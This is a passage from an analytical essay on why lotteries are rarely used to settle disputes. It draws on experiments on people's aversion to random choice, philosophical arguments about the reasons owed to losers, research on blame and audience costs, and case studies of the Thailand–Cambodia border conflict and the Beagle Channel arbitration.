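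- five moves of rock-paper-scissors, fixed in advance and played against everyone else in the group;
- guessing which painting in each of five pairs Bouacida preferred;
- an arbitrary formula that ranked people by the digits of a clock time.

All of these were about as unpredictable as the lottery, and participants' expectations of winning did not correlate with their results. Still, 61% preferred rock-paper-scissors or the paintings to the lottery. Overconfidence does not explain this preference, since only about half of them expected to do better in the alternative. The arbitrary formula got just 43% of the votes. Many participants were willing to leave the outcome to chance but preferred a method that looked like a contest.

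Control was part of the appeal. When participants could choose their own odd and even bets, the lottery's share of the votes rose from 39% to 50%, which fits Langer's finding that office workers valued tickets they had picked themselves. Merit seems to have mattered less. In one version, participants chose their moves for rock-paper-scissors and then learned that the prizes would go to the worst players. They voted for the game about as often as before. Either they enjoyed the ritual of playing or, as Bouacida and Foucart admit, they did not take in such a strange rule.

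In 2023, the two economists repeated the experiment with 577 Americans. In their report, again titled *Rituals of Reason*, Bouacida and Foucart (2024) found that 78% preferred rock-paper-scissors to the lottery and 56% preferred even the arbitrary formula. According to the project's replication notes, *Rituals of Reasons*, participants had control over the alternatives but not over the lottery. The figures under the same arrangement in 2021 were 74% and 46%, so only the preference for a contest looks solid.

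People also stated how much money they would need to switch methods. The average was between $1.32 and $1.41, although either method gave them a half chance at the $2 prize, worth $1 on average. Those who had chosen the lottery asked for as much as everyone else. Many people were probably trying to get a larger bonus, so these answers are weak evidence of how strongly they felt.

Real lotteries have met similar resistance. In 2009, French-speaking Belgium tried filling oversubscribed secondary schools by lot. Parents and journalists named the policy the "lottery law", and it lasted a year. France used lots to break ties for university places until 2018, when it adopted a system with many more criteria. American courts can set aside "arbitrary" decisions by government agencies, and Bouacida and Foucart note that the Supreme Court has treated random devices as arbitrary. One exception is New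 Zealand's Health Research Council, which has awarded some research grants by lot since 2013.

### What the loser can be told

Much of this resistance rests on the principle that people who lose by a public decision are entitled to ask why. A judge can point to the evidence, and a minister can point to a policy, so the loser can check the reasoning, argue with it and perhaps appeal. After a coin toss, nobody can give a reason for the result that relates to the case. Michal Bobek made a similar complaint about the draw for the medicines agency.

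Jon Elster thought that this demand often goes too far. His lectures, *Taming Chance* (Elster 1987), grew out of a seminar in Oslo where a colleague suggested that courts settle custody disputes by tossing a coin, much as the Michigan judge later did. Elster argued that people avoid lotteries, even where the case for them seems compelling, because they hate to admit that an important question has no reasoned answer: "Rather than accept the limits of reason we prefer the rituals of reason." They commission another report or add another criterion until they find some small difference that can decide the matter.

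The ritual of searching for reasons takes time, and in an emergency both patients may die while the doctors look for a tie-breaker. It can also give weak reasons more weight than they deserve. But people who keep looking sometimes find a good reason they had missed, and nobody can know beforehand whether one exists. Elster's diagnosis is most convincing when the search has gone on for years and both sides have heard every argument.

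The political theorist Peter Stone defends lotteries because they ignore reasons, which he calls their sanitizing effect in *Three Arguments for Lotteries* (2010). A coin ignores bribes and family ties as well as a patient's chances of recovery. According to a review of his book *The Luck of the Draw* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Stone thinks lots should be drawn only when the bad reasons that a lottery keeps out outweigh the good ones. This fits the students' greater tolerance of the coin when the doctor was related to a patient. It also fits *United States v. Holmes*, an American case that followed a shipwreck in 1841, in which the judge held that the people in an overloaded lifeboat should have drawn lots before throwing anyone out.

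A draw over Kashmir would have excluded threats and arbitrators' bias, but also the wishes of the Kashmiris, which were about the best reason anyone had for giving the territory to either country. A draw therefore fails Stone's test when compared with a plebiscite, but does much better when compared with the war, which did not consult the Kashmiris either.

In *Good Reasons for Losers*, the philosopher Kai Spiekermann accepts that losers are owed a reason and argues that a lottery can supply one. He says the organiser should be able to tell the loser truthfully that the odds were fair and that "you could easily have won". A coin toss meets this standard because a slightly different flick of the thumb would have reversed the result.

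Some draws with the same odds do not meet it. Suppose two 50-year-olds compete for something, and the organiser chooses between them using the lottery numbers that once determined where they went to university. Neither remembers the numbers, so each seems to have an even chance. But if the loser had drawn a different number, he might have studied in another city, made other friends and become a rather different person, so it is not very convincing to tell him that he could easily have won. His hopes were also empty from the start, because the result had been settled decades earlier.

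Rivals who do not trust each other also have to guard against a rigged draw. In a story Elster tells, which may well be a legend, Darius and his competitors for the Persian throne agreed that it should go to the man whose horse neighed first at an appointed place. Darius had his horse taken there with a mare beforehand. To prevent such tricks, Elster suggests using a past event whose outcome nobody knows, with one side naming the event and the other deciding which result favours whom. Spiekermann's argument counts against using past events, because the loser never really had a chance. Two hostile states would probably accept that drawback, since a loser who suspects a trick has a much stronger complaint.

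"You could easily have won" is also a rather weak reason when the odds are lopsided. Spiekermann uses "easily" to mean that a small change would have reversed the result, whatever the probabilities. A state that lost a draw with the odds 90 to 10 against it might find little consolation in that.

A simpler reply is that people need to justify only the decision to use a lottery. Elster points out that drawing lots is a deliberate choice, so people can defend or attack it like any other. The Michigan judge could have said that both parents had an equal claim to Christmas, that the girls could not be in two places at once and that another month of argument would do them no good. None of this explains why one parent won, but it gives the other a reason to accept the result. That seems enough when the claims really are equal, as with jury service. A side that believes its claim is better will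 say, sometimes rightly, that the organiser should have examined the claims.

Even a well-justified lottery may leave something to regret. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews suggests that a patient who loses a draw for a kidney suffers an injustice because nobody could have expected the patient to stay out of the draw, even though the hospital was right to hold it.

### Whether people accept it and whether they should

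Surveys and experiments measure legitimacy, meaning whether people will in fact accept a procedure. Stone and Spiekermann write about justification, meaning whether people have good reason to accept it. A procedure can have one without the other. When Brighton and Hove, in England, began to allocate some school places by lot, there was an outcry. Saunders (2008), in *The Equality of Lotteries*, defends lotteries for such cases, arguing that children with equal claims should have equal chances. That argument would not have calmed many of the parents, but the outcry does not refute it.

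Legitimacy is what matters in explaining why states so rarely draw lots. A government that expects its public to reject a draw has a reason to avoid one, even if the public would be wrong to reject it.

Even a modest aversion that many people don't share can have this effect. A large minority of the voters in the 2021 experiment, about 39%, chose the lottery over a contest or a guessing game. Majority voting exaggerates a modest preference. If 61% of a population would vote against a lottery, a committee of nine people picked from it at random would reject one about 75% of the time, and an assembly of 101 would do so about 99% of the time. So individuals may toss coins fairly often in private even though parliaments hardly ever approve doing so.

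### From patients to provinces

People in these studies were comparing a lottery with other peaceful procedures, not with war, which is the comparison in Powell's proof. The Swiss respondents could prefer negotiations without giving anything up, and the students could save the young man without anyone starting a fight.

The studies also asked mostly neutral people to judge other people's claims. Most students thought the two patients' arguments were equally strong, yet few of them would toss a coin. The public on each side of a territorial dispute usually thinks its own country is right, so it doesn't see the claims as equal. A poll of Indians or Pakistanis would very likely have shown even less support for a coin toss over Kashmir than the hospital experiments did for one between patients.

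Some features of interstate disputes should make a lottery easier to accept. Many are deadlocked, and each side suspects that any arbitrator will favour the other. Among the students, deadlock and suspicion both markedly increased support for the coin, perhaps to about double. States would also draw lots only by agreement, whereas the Swiss government would have imposed its lottery on the losing community. A government that agreed beforehand has less right to demand an explanation, although the people living in the disputed province may not have agreed.

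Philosophers who defend lotteries usually assume that the claims are equal or, like John Broome, that each claimant's chance should match the strength of its claim. Powell's draw instead sets the odds by military strength, so A has a 60% chance of winning the island and B has 40%, even if B has the better claim. A government can defend those odds to its public as better than a war, but it cannot honestly call them fair. Equal odds would be easier to defend, but the stronger state may refuse them.

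How much would the lack of a reason have to matter before it ruled out a draw for the island? Suppose that whichever state loses the draw suffers an additional loss of ℓ, because nobody can tell its people why the other side won. If A's chance is x, both states prefer the draw to war only if

100x − (1 − x)ℓ ≥ 48 and 100(1 − x) − xℓ ≥ 32.

Adding the two inequalities gives 100 − ℓ ≥ 80, so some odds will suit both states as long as ℓ is at most 20. Resentment would rule out a lottery only if it were as bad as losing more than a fifth of the island, which is the share the war would destroy.

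This assumes that defeat in war causes no such resentment. But losing a war doesn't give the loser a reason related to who deserved the island either. If people resent losing a war as much as losing a lottery, the demand for reasons does not make war more attractive than a lottery. It does so only if they see war as a test of courage and skill, as the online voters may have seen rock-paper-scissors.

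Other peaceful settlements meet the demand for reasons better than a lottery does. A government that negotiates a border can point to the other side's concessions, and one that loses in court can blame the judgment. This demand therefore helps explain why states that want to avoid war choose negotiation or courts over lotteries, but it explains much less about why other states fight.

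## Thailand and Cambodia: leaders who are blamed for losing

In August 2025, Thailand's Constitutional Court removed the prime minister, Paetongtarn Shinawatra, over a telephone call in which she had tried to calm a border dispute with Cambodia. She gave up no territory in the call, and nobody is known to have proposed a lottery during the dispute. But her removal shows that a leader can lose office merely for seeming to concede, and a leader who offered to draw lots for the same land would be choosing to risk losing all of it.

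### A temple lost in court

France, which then ruled Cambodia, agreed on a border with Siam (now Thailand) in 1904. Near the temple of Preah Vihear, the border was supposed to follow the watershed. French officers later drew a map that put the temple on the Cambodian side, and Siam did not object. A survey in 1934–35 found that the map and the watershed differed, but Thailand went on publishing maps that showed the temple in Cambodia. Thailand occupied the temple in 1954, and Cambodia sued in 1959.

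The judges ruled for Cambodia by nine votes to three (International Court of Justice, *Temple of Preah Vihear*, 1962). They relied on Thailand's fifty years of silence about the map and did not decide where the watershed ran (International Court of Justice, *Case Concerning the Temple of Preah Vihear (Merits)*). Cambodia won again in 2013, after deadly clashes around the temple (UN News, *UN court rules for Cambodia in Preah Vihear temple dispute with Thailand*, 2013).

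On 15 June 2025, Cambodia wrote to the Court about three other temples and a border area called the Emerald Triangle, where a Cambodian soldier had died in a skirmish in May. Thailand refused to take part. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs argued in *Thailand’s position in response to Cambodia’s submission* (2025) that bringing in a third party does not always keep neighbours friendly, and that the two governments should use their joint border committees instead.

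Thailand stopped accepting the Court's compulsory jurisdiction in 1960, meaning that it no longer agreed in advance to be sued there. Its refusal therefore began before its defeat in 1962, though after Cambodia had brought the case. Thailand also has a much larger army than Cambodia, so it has less need of an outside judge and less reason to accept even odds in a lottery.

### A call to "uncle"

On the day Cambodia wrote to the Court, Paetongtarn phoned Hun Sen, who had led Cambodia for 38 years before his son Hun Manet became prime minister. She called him "uncle" and described a Thai army commander as her opponent. Hun Sen recorded the conversation, and the recording became public three days later. That evening the Bhumjaithai Party, her largest coalition partner, left the government.

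The Constitutional Court suspended Prime Minister Paetongtarn Shinawatra on 1 July, after 36 senators petitioned it, and dismissed her on 29 August by six votes to three, according to Thailand's Public Relations Department's *Constitutional Court Dismisses Suspended PM Paetongtarn Shinawatra from Office for Ethics Violation*. The judges did not find her dishonest. Sexton and Kapoor (2025) report in *Thailand PM Paetongtarn Shinawatra sacked over Cambodia call* that one judge said her conduct had "fueled public suspicion that she was siding with Cambodia". She replied that she had been trying to protect lives.

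The call was probably not the only reason the court removed Paetongtarn. She was the fifth prime minister it had removed in 17 years, and it had dismissed her predecessor, from the same party, on ethics charges a year earlier. International IDEA's *Thailand* (2025) places her removal in a longer pattern of conservative or military-aligned forces driving out leaders linked to her family. Her remark about the commander also insulted a powerful army, and a leader could make concessions without doing that. The coalition partner's exit is better evidence of the political harm the call itself did her, because it came within hours.

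By then Paetongtarn's opponents had a recording because Hun Sen had leaked it. The first approach about a lottery would almost certainly be private too, and the rival could leak it in the same way. If Paetongtarn had asked in confidence whether Cambodia might accept a coin toss, a leak of that question would have been much more damaging than the recording of her calling Hun Sen "uncle".

### The election after the fighting

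Full-scale fighting broke out on 24 July, while Paetongtarn was suspended, and lasted five days. It killed more than 40 people and drove around 300,000 from their homes. Anutin Charnvirakul, the leader of Bhumjaithai, became prime minister in September. The two armies fought again for most of December. When they stopped on the 27th, Thai troops held most of the contested areas.

Anutin then campaigned as the defender of the country's land, according to Reuters' *Thailand's PM Anutin staked his election on nationalism — and won* (2026). His party won about 193 of the 500 seats in February 2026. Lee argues in *Hangyu Lee on Thailand's nationalist election shift* (2026) that the border conflict reshaped the vote. According to DW, Anutin was the first Thai premier in two decades to be voted back into office. His new coalition included Paetongtarn's party.

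One leader who sounded conciliatory lost office, while Anutin, who presided over a successful military campaign, kept it. These are only two cases, and Thai forces did well in December. If they had lost the contested areas, Anutin might have lost office because of his slogan about guarding the land.

The dispute was still open in late 2026. In May Thailand ended a 2001 agreement on talks about an area of sea that may hold oil and gas worth $300 billion. Cambodia responded by starting compulsory conciliation under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Thailand agreed to send representatives but suspended other two-way talks, including those on the land border, according to the South China Morning Post's *Thailand to join UN maritime arbitration with Cambodia* (2026). (Conciliators only make recommendations, which either government can reject, so this is not arbitration, despite the headline.)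 In October, Hun Manet said that the ceasefire was holding but that questions of sovereignty remained unresolved, according to Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Cambodia Remains Committed to Peaceful Settlement of Border Dispute with Thailand* (2026). In November he said that President Trump had offered continued American support for a peaceful settlement, according to The Star's *Cambodian PM Manet shares Trump’s pledge for continued US support* (2026).

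### The commander who threw dice

The blame argument is that a leader has fewer excuses for losing a draw than for losing a war. Defeat in war can be put down to the enemy's aggression, the generals' mistakes or an ally who never came, but a leader who loses a draw signed the agreement to hold it, and the country might still have the land if the leader had refused.

In a passage that Elster quotes from their textbook *Games and Decisions* (1957), R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa imagined a congressional inquiry into a military commander whose plan had ended in disaster. They asked how Congress would react if he defended himself by saying he had chosen the plan by throwing dice.

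The commander might well have been right to use the dice. Suppose he can guard only one of two passes. He will lose 30 men if the enemy attacks through the northern pass while it is unguarded, 10 if they attack through the southern pass while it is unguarded, and none if they attack the pass he is guarding. If he always guards the north, the enemy will learn this and attack through the south, and he will lose 10 men every time. If he guards the north with probability g, he can expect to lose 30(1 − g) men to a northern attack and 10g to a southern one. These are equal when g is 3/4, so he can then expect to lose 7.5 men wherever the enemy attacks.

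So the commander should throw dice and guard the south one time in four. But if the enemy comes through the north on one of those days, he loses 30 men and has to explain why he left the more dangerous pass open. A commander who always guards the north loses more men on average but never has to explain that. Elster concludes that any self-interested official would avoid the gamble too, because people care little about whether it was sensible beforehand and judge it by whether it succeeded.

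A leader who proposes settling a dispute by lottery is in a worse position than the commander, who at least had to keep the enemy guessing. The leader gambles in public, and everyone knows that the leader could have chosen not to draw lots.

Lots can also protect people from blame. Elster cites Augustine's advice that church ministers should draw lots if they could not agree on who should flee persecution and who should stay. Thomas Gataker, an English clergyman who wrote a treatise on lots in 1619, explained that nobody could then accuse those who stayed of presumption or those who fled of cowardice. The lot protected the ministers because each of them had to either flee or stay, and it settled which. It would have given less protection to a bishop who had proposed lots when everyone could have fled.

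### Blame for bad luck

People punish others for results that were a matter of luck. *Why Blame?* (2013), by Mehmet Gurdal, Joshua Miller and Aldo Rustichini, describes an experiment in which an agent chose between a safe payment and a lottery on behalf of a principal. The principal received the proceeds and then divided a separate sum between the agent and a third person. Principals blamed agents for how the lottery turned out, although the agents had no influence on it. They did so even when the agent had chosen the safe payment, so an agent could be punished because the lottery would have paid more.

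Political leaders are seldom blamed for refusing a draw that their country would have won. If a government refuses to draw lots for an island, the draw never takes place, and voters never learn that the country would have won. But everyone can see a lost draw, and the leader who agreed to it gets all the blame.

Gurdal and colleagues suggest that people carry over a habit from ordinary life, where a bad result is often a sign of carelessness or incompetence, and punishing it gives agents a reason to try harder. Effort can't change the result of a coin toss, so the habit is misplaced there. It is less misplaced in a lottery between states, because voters can fairly hold a government to account for the odds it negotiated and for its decision to draw at all.

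An experiment with dice comes closer to the commander's case. In *Accidental Outcomes Guide Punishment in a "Trembling Hand" Game* (2009), Fiery Cushman and colleagues let one player choose which of several dice would divide some money. Each die could produce a selfish, fair or generous split, but each made a different one likely. The second player knew which die the first had picked and could reward or punish the first player. The resulting split affected the second player's response more than the choice of die did. A leader who negotiated excellent odds and lost could likewise expect little credit for them.

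But people can shift blame by giving the decision to someone else. In *Shifting the Blame* (2012), Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher put participants in groups of four. The first player could give everyone 5 points, give 9 each to themselves and the second player and 1 each to the other two, or let the second player choose between these splits. One of the other two could then pay to reduce anyone's points. When the first player handed over the decision and the second chose the unfair split, the second received most of the punishment.

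This helps explain why a leader who must settle might prefer a court to a lottery. The Thai governments that lost at Preah Vihear could complain that the judges had relied on a French map. A leader who loses a draw has no judges to accuse of misreading a treaty and can blame only bad luck, as Sandro Gozi did when Milan lost.

### What happens to leaders who lose wars

Voters often do not forgive leaders for losing wars, although the argument so far has assumed that they do. In *The Decider's Dilemma* (2011), Sarah Croco separated leaders who were responsible for a war from leaders who had inherited one. She counted leaders as culpable if the war began under them, or if they took over during it and had a political connection to a culpable predecessor. By this definition, President Truman was culpable for the Korean War, but President Eisenhower, who came from the other party, was not.

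Croco found that domestic audiences tended to punish culpable leaders who lost and to spare those who had inherited the war. Culpable leaders were also more likely to get a favourable result, which fits the idea that they fight harder because they have more to fear. Blaming the enemy therefore works less well than the simple argument suggests, at least for the leader in office when the war began.

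Her distinction also suggests when a leader could most safely lose a lottery. The leader who signs the agreement is fully culpable, but a successor from another party who merely carried it out would have a good excuse. If a government agreed to hold the draw ten years later, the leader who signed might escape the worst of the blame because nobody had lost yet, and the successor might escape it because somebody else had signed. But a successor who can blame a rival for the agreement can also win votes by withdrawing from it.

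Democratic leaders may have the least reason to fear the result of a war. In *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War* (2010), Alexandre Debs and Hein Goemans use data on leaders' careers to argue that democratic leaders' time in office depends relatively little on how wars end, and that they fare relatively well after leaving. A defeated dictator, by contrast, may go to prison or be shot. Debs and Goemans conclude that leaders with less to lose personally find it easier to make concessions. If so, two secure democracies should be the most likely pair of states to try a lottery, but also the most likely to settle their dispute without one.

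### Threats, promises and audience costs

In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007), Michael Tomz tested whether voters punish a leader for backing down. He surveyed more than a thousand American adults, who read about a country that had invaded its neighbour. In one version, the president said that the United States would stay out, and it did. In another, the president threatened to use force but did nothing when the invader carried on. The invasion succeeded either way, but about 49% disapproved of the president who had made the empty threat, compared with about 33% for the one who had stayed out.

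The 16-percentage-point difference is the audience cost. It would matter in a lottery if the leader had sworn never to give up the island, as leaders in such disputes usually have. A leader who then lost the draw would have to break either that oath or the promise to obey the result.

Audience costs could in principle make a lottery work. If voters punish leaders who break their word, a leader who publicly promised to respect the draw would have a reason to hand over the island after losing. This might supply the penalty that the island example lacked. But voters would have to punish a leader for keeping land that they believe is theirs. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard argue in *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011) that publics care more about a policy's substance than about whether it matches what the leader said before. If they are right, voters would quickly forgive the broken promise.

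Other critics question how large audience costs are or what they consist of. Marc Trachtenberg examined about a dozen crises between great powers in *Audience Costs* (2012) and found little evidence that audience costs decided any of them. In *Decomposing Audience Costs* (2016), Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger showed that part of the disapproval in experiments like Tomz's comes from people who dislike the threat itself and would have disapproved even if the president had carried it out. A survey about a distant invasion also leaves out the parties, generals and newspapers that turn disapproval into a lost office. In Thailand, the leader lost office mainly through the actions of a coalition partner, 36 senators and six judges.

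Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz, in *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (2012), found that voters were more forgiving of a president who backed down if the president said that new information had changed the situation. A leader who gives up an island after six months of defeats can say that the army turned out to be weaker than everyone hoped. Losing the island in a lottery gives a leader no such explanation, because the only new information is who won.

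### Leaders who gamble anyway

Some leaders take large gambles that might cost them their jobs, which weakens the blame argument. In *War and Punishment* (2000), Goemans studied why governments that are losing a war so often keep fighting. In his account, defeated democratic leaders lose office but little else, and fully repressive rulers can usually survive a modest defeat. Rulers in between, who repress some of their people but cannot hold down all of them, face exile, prison or death whether they lose by a little or a lot. A bad peace would ruin them anyway, so they may as well fight on for a small chance of victory. Political scientists call this gambling for resurrection. Goemans's main example is Germany in the First World War, whose leaders increased their demands as their prospects got worse.

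Giacomo Chiozza and Goemans extended the argument to the start of wars in *Leaders and International Conflict* (2011). Leaders who risked removal by a coup or revolt were more likely to start conflicts, while those who risked only an ordinary loss of office were less likely to. A victory can deter plotters, and even an inconclusive war gives rulers a reason to send officers who might overthrow them to the front.

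These leaders ought to favor lotteries. Suppose a ruler has a 20% chance of winning a war for the island and will lose office after a defeat, a compromise or a lost draw. The ruler can stay in office only by winning, so any draw with more than a 20% chance is better than fighting. The enemy has an 80% chance of winning the war, but the war would destroy a fifth of the island, so fighting is worth only 64% of the intact island's value to the enemy. It should therefore be willing to offer the ruler up to a 36% chance in a draw. Both sides would gain from a draw that gives the ruler any chance between 20% and 36%.

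Time is a better explanation than blame for this ruler's refusal. Blame cannot explain it, because losing office is the worst that can happen either way. But a ruler who fights stays in office while the war lasts, just as the Tamil Tigers kept territory for as long as they kept fighting. If the ruler could otherwise govern for five more years, and the war will take 18 months, fighting guarantees 18 months in office and gives a 20% chance of the other 42, for an average of 26.4 months. To match that, a draw held today would have to offer at least a 44% chance of the full 60 months, and the enemy will not agree to more than 36%. On these figures, no draw can satisfy both sides once the war is likely to last more than a year.

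War also makes the gamble harder to see, because nobody publishes the odds of an offensive and a ruler can call it a duty, a plan or a turning point. A lottery's odds are public, so a ruler who accepted a 36% chance would be admitting that the war was probably lost, and in a shaky regime that admission alone might bring on the coup. Paetongtarn lost her coalition partner over what she said on the telephone, before any agreement existed. If leaders are punished when they propose the draw, good odds do not help them much, and neither does the excuse of bad luck, which is available only to leaders who are still in office when they lose.

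### Leaving the dispute alone

Most leaders in territorial disputes are not doomed, and they have a third choice besides war and a lottery, which is to do nothing. Suppose that A's leader wants only to stay in office and faces these invented chances of doing so:

| What happens | Chance that A's leader stays in office |
|---|---|
| A wins the island, by war or by lot | 90% |
| A loses a war | 40% |
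| A loses a draw | 10% |
| A leaves the dispute alone | 75% |

With a 60% chance of winning, the leader has a 70% chance of staying in office after a war (0.6 × 90% plus 0.4 × 40%), but only a 58% chance after a lottery with the same odds. The leader would need at least a 75% chance of winning the lottery to prefer it to war, but B will not offer more than 68%. So extra blame for losing a lottery can rule it out even though both countries would gain from it.

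This leader would not start the war either, because leaving the dispute alone is safer than a war or a draw. Even if losing a draw brought no more blame than losing a war, the leader would want a 70% chance of winning the draw before choosing it over leaving the dispute alone, and B will not offer that much. Where a dispute can continue, ordinary caution is enough to prevent a lottery. Blame for choosing a draw matters more when war is about to start, because the leader then has to risk defeat either way.

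The Thai government in late 2026 is close to the quiet case and, like B on the island, has little reason to draw lots. Its troops hold most of the contested land, the prime minister won an election by promising to guard it, and the ceasefire is holding.

None of these studies asked people about a leader who lost territory by lottery, and nobody seems to have run that experiment for a dispute between states. It would not be hard to tell four groups that a province went to a neighbouring state, give each group a different cause (a war, a court ruling, a negotiated treaty or a lottery), and ask whether the leader should resign. About 150 people per group would usually be enough to detect a difference between two groups as large as the one Tomz found. A fifth group could read about a leader who only proposed a lottery, which the neighbour refused.

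## The Beagle Channel award: ratification and refusal

In 1971, Argentina and Chile agreed to let five judges decide which of them owned three small islands near Cape Horn. Either country could lose all three, and both promised to obey the ruling. The judges gave the islands to Chile in 1977. Argentina rejected the award, and in December 1978 it was about to invade.

The dispute arose from an 1881 boundary treaty that gave Chile every island south of the Beagle Channel as far as Cape Horn, and gave Argentina the islands in the Atlantic east of Tierra del Fuego, but did not specify where the channel ended. Chile held that the channel ran east past the islands of Picton, Nueva and Lennox, which put all three south of it. Argentina held that the channel turned south before reaching them, which put them in the Atlantic.

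The islands are barren and cover about 400 square kilometres. But by the 1970s the law of the sea was beginning to give the owner of a coast economic rights up to 200 miles offshore. Mark Laudy writes in *The Vatican Mediation of the Beagle Channel Dispute* that both governments also expected to find oil nearby and that they linked the islands to their claims in Antarctica.

Between 1915 and 1964 Argentina and Chile tried five times to send the dispute to arbitration, and failed each time. In 1967 Chile invoked a 1902 treaty that made the British Crown their permanent arbitrator. Argentina at first denied that the treaty applied. Under the agreement they later signed, five judges from the International Court of Justice would decide the case, and the Crown could accept or reject their decision but not change it. The judges had to give reasons on every point, and the award would be legally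 binding with almost no right of appeal. Each country asked for all three islands. The United Nations' *Dispute between Argentina and Chile concerning the Beagle Channel* (1977) contains the full terms.

### Arbitration as a gamble

Arbitration of this kind is the nearest common relative of a lottery settlement. Ex ante, each side has some chance of getting the islands. Ex post, one side may have lost everything at issue, and it still has its army. If Argentina believed it had an even chance in court, the agreement was worth about as much to it as a coin toss. (A court can also split the difference. This one ran the boundary roughly down the middle of the channel, but it did not split the three islands.)

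States may find a court easier to accept than a draw because nobody states the odds. Suppose neither government would stake the islands on less than a 55% chance. No lottery could satisfy both, but a court could if each government's lawyers put its chances at 60%. The optimism that rules out a draw can therefore help bring about arbitration, though it also makes losing a worse surprise.

The state with the better legal case has a further reason to avoid a draw at even odds, which would give its case no weight. *Bringing Law to the Table* (Huth, Croco and Appel, 2013) examined all negotiated settlements of territorial disputes from 1945 to 2000 and found that states with a strong legal advantage were more likely to get favourable terms.

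### From the award to the edge of war

The Crown announced the award on 2 May 1977 and gave the parties nine months to carry it out. Three days later an Argentine admiral arrived in Santiago to propose talks about the award's implications. The talks were officially about carrying out the award, but Argentina soon used them to reopen the question of who owned the islands. In December it apparently offered to leave the three islands to Chile in return for joint ownership of three others further south, including Cape Horn Island. Chile refused because it thought it already owned those as well.

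On 25 January 1978, about a week before the deadline, Argentina declared the award null and void. Derecho Internacional Público's *Declaración de Nulidad Argentina al Laudo de su Majestad Británica de 1977* (2010) reproduces the declaration, which lists six kinds of flaw. Argentina accused the judges of misstating its arguments, contradicting themselves, misreading the 1881 treaty, getting geography and history wrong, favouring Chile, and giving opinions on places outside the case. It also denied ever having regarded the three islands as "an indivisible whole". If so, the islands were indivisible mainly because both countries had asked for all of them.

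Argentina had an obvious incentive to refuse the award. Obeying would have left it with none of the islands, while refusing put them back in dispute, and Argentina was the stronger military power. The agreement said the award was binding but set no penalty for ignoring it. A state that lost a draw for an island but still had an army would be in the same position.

Direct talks went on until the end of October 1978 and failed on every important point. Both countries mobilised. Chile proposed going to the International Court of Justice, and Argentina signalled that it would treat this as a cause for war.

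Argentina accepted a proposal for mediation, and on 12 December the two foreign ministers met in Buenos Aires to choose a mediator. They agreed on the Pope within minutes. Later that day, while the Chileans were preparing the documents, the Argentine minister telephoned to say that the junta, the group of officers who ruled Argentina, had stripped President Jorge Videla of his authority in the matter, although he had already approved the choice.

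According to one report that Laudy cites, the junta set the invasion for 22 December, then postponed it a day because of bad weather. On the morning of the 23rd, Pope John Paul II told both governments that he was sending an envoy. In *The Beagle crisis revisited, 1978*, Arraes also concludes from Brazilian diplomatic papers that only the Pope's intervention prevented a war.

### The second negotiating table

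The crisis is hard to understand as a dispute between two unified states, because Argentina's president and foreign minister had accepted the Pope as mediator but could not commit their country to that decision.

Robert Putnam's *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988) describes such negotiations as a two-level game. Negotiators for the two countries try to reach a tentative agreement (Level I), and each has to get it ratified at home (Level II). Putnam uses "ratification" for any decision at home that an agreement needs in order to take effect, whether or not anyone votes. Labour unions can withhold it by refusing to cooperate with an austerity programme, and in 1930 Japan's military had a special role in ratifying a naval treaty. Dictatorships therefore have a Level II as well. On 12 December 1978 the ministers took only minutes to reach a Level I agreement, which failed at Level II within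 hours.

A country's win-set is all the agreements it would ratify. A deal is possible only if the two countries' win-sets overlap. A small win-set makes a deal less likely, but it also helps a negotiator, who can truthfully say that the people at home would never accept less. Leaders bargaining over the odds in a lottery could use the same argument. If each said their army would insist on a 65% chance, there could be no lottery, and neither could tell whether the other was bluffing.

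Putnam also distinguishes two ways of breaking a promise. In voluntary defection, a leader could keep the agreement but gains more by breaking it. In involuntary defection, the leader wants to keep it but cannot get it ratified. Most of the island example concerned voluntary defection, because it treated each state as a single actor.

Videla seems to have claimed that his defection was involuntary. He reportedly told the Pope's ambassador in Buenos Aires that extremists in the junta would replace him if he did not order the invasion. Putnam warns that a negotiator may pass off a voluntary defection as an involuntary one, and Videla had good reason to appear helpless to the ambassador. But the junta had just overruled him, so he may well have been telling the truth.

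In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis turned the idea of domestic consent into a general theory. A policy can change only if every veto player prefers the change to the status quo. Adding a veto player therefore never enlarges the set of possible changes and usually shrinks it, especially if the new player wants something different from the rest. If three bodies in each of two countries must approve a settlement, and each has an independent 80% chance of doing so, all three in one country will approve it about 51% of the time, and all six about 26%.

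This arithmetic applies to every kind of settlement. A lottery has the added difficulty that the people who approve the draw do not yet know its result.

### Consent to the draw and consent to its result

Suppose A can draw lots with B for the island, with a 60 percent chance of winning. A's leader values this draw at 60 and an open dispute at 40, so the leader would gain from the draw, but needs the consent of a coalition partner, parliament and the army.

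| | Winning | Losing | Draw at 60% | Dispute left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition partner | 100 | 0 | 60 | 45 |
| Parliament | 100 | 0 | 60 | 50 |
| Army | 70 | 0 | 42 | 50 |

The army gains less than the others from winning because either result would end a dispute that justifies its budget. It therefore prefers the status quo, and its opposition is enough to stop the draw. Better odds would not change this, since the army would want at least a 71% chance of winning and B will not offer more than 68%, even if it expects a war. The leader might still get the army's consent by promising it a larger budget, worth at least 8, whatever the result of the draw.

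Now suppose the army values winning as highly as everyone else does. All three bodies prefer the draw to an open dispute, so they consent to it, and A then loses the draw.

| | Dispute left open | Draw at 60%, if A obeys | Having lost, and obeying | Having lost, and attacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition partner | 45 | 60 | 0 | −20 |
| Parliament | 50 | 60 | 0 | −10 |
| Army | 50 | 60 | 0 | 30 |

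The coalition partner and parliament would keep the agreement, because a war would bring them taxes and lost trade. The army would rather attack, since it might still win the island. If the army can remove any leader who tries to stop it, A will break the agreement even though everyone consented and the leader meant to keep it.

An army that already plans to disobey has even more reason to consent than one that means to obey, because it can expect 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 30 = 72 from the draw instead of 60. B therefore learns very little from the army's vote beforehand about whether it will obey.

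If B can foresee the attack, it should refuse the draw. Assuming that B itself would obey the result, it gets nothing if it loses the draw and a war worth 32 if it wins. With a 40% chance of winning, the draw is worth 12.8 to B, compared with 32 from fighting straight away. No odds would make the draw better for B than fighting, because even a win only gives it the war it could have had anyway.

A penalty could solve the problem only if the army itself lost more than 30. Trade sanctions would mostly hurt the coalition partner and parliament, which were already willing to obey.

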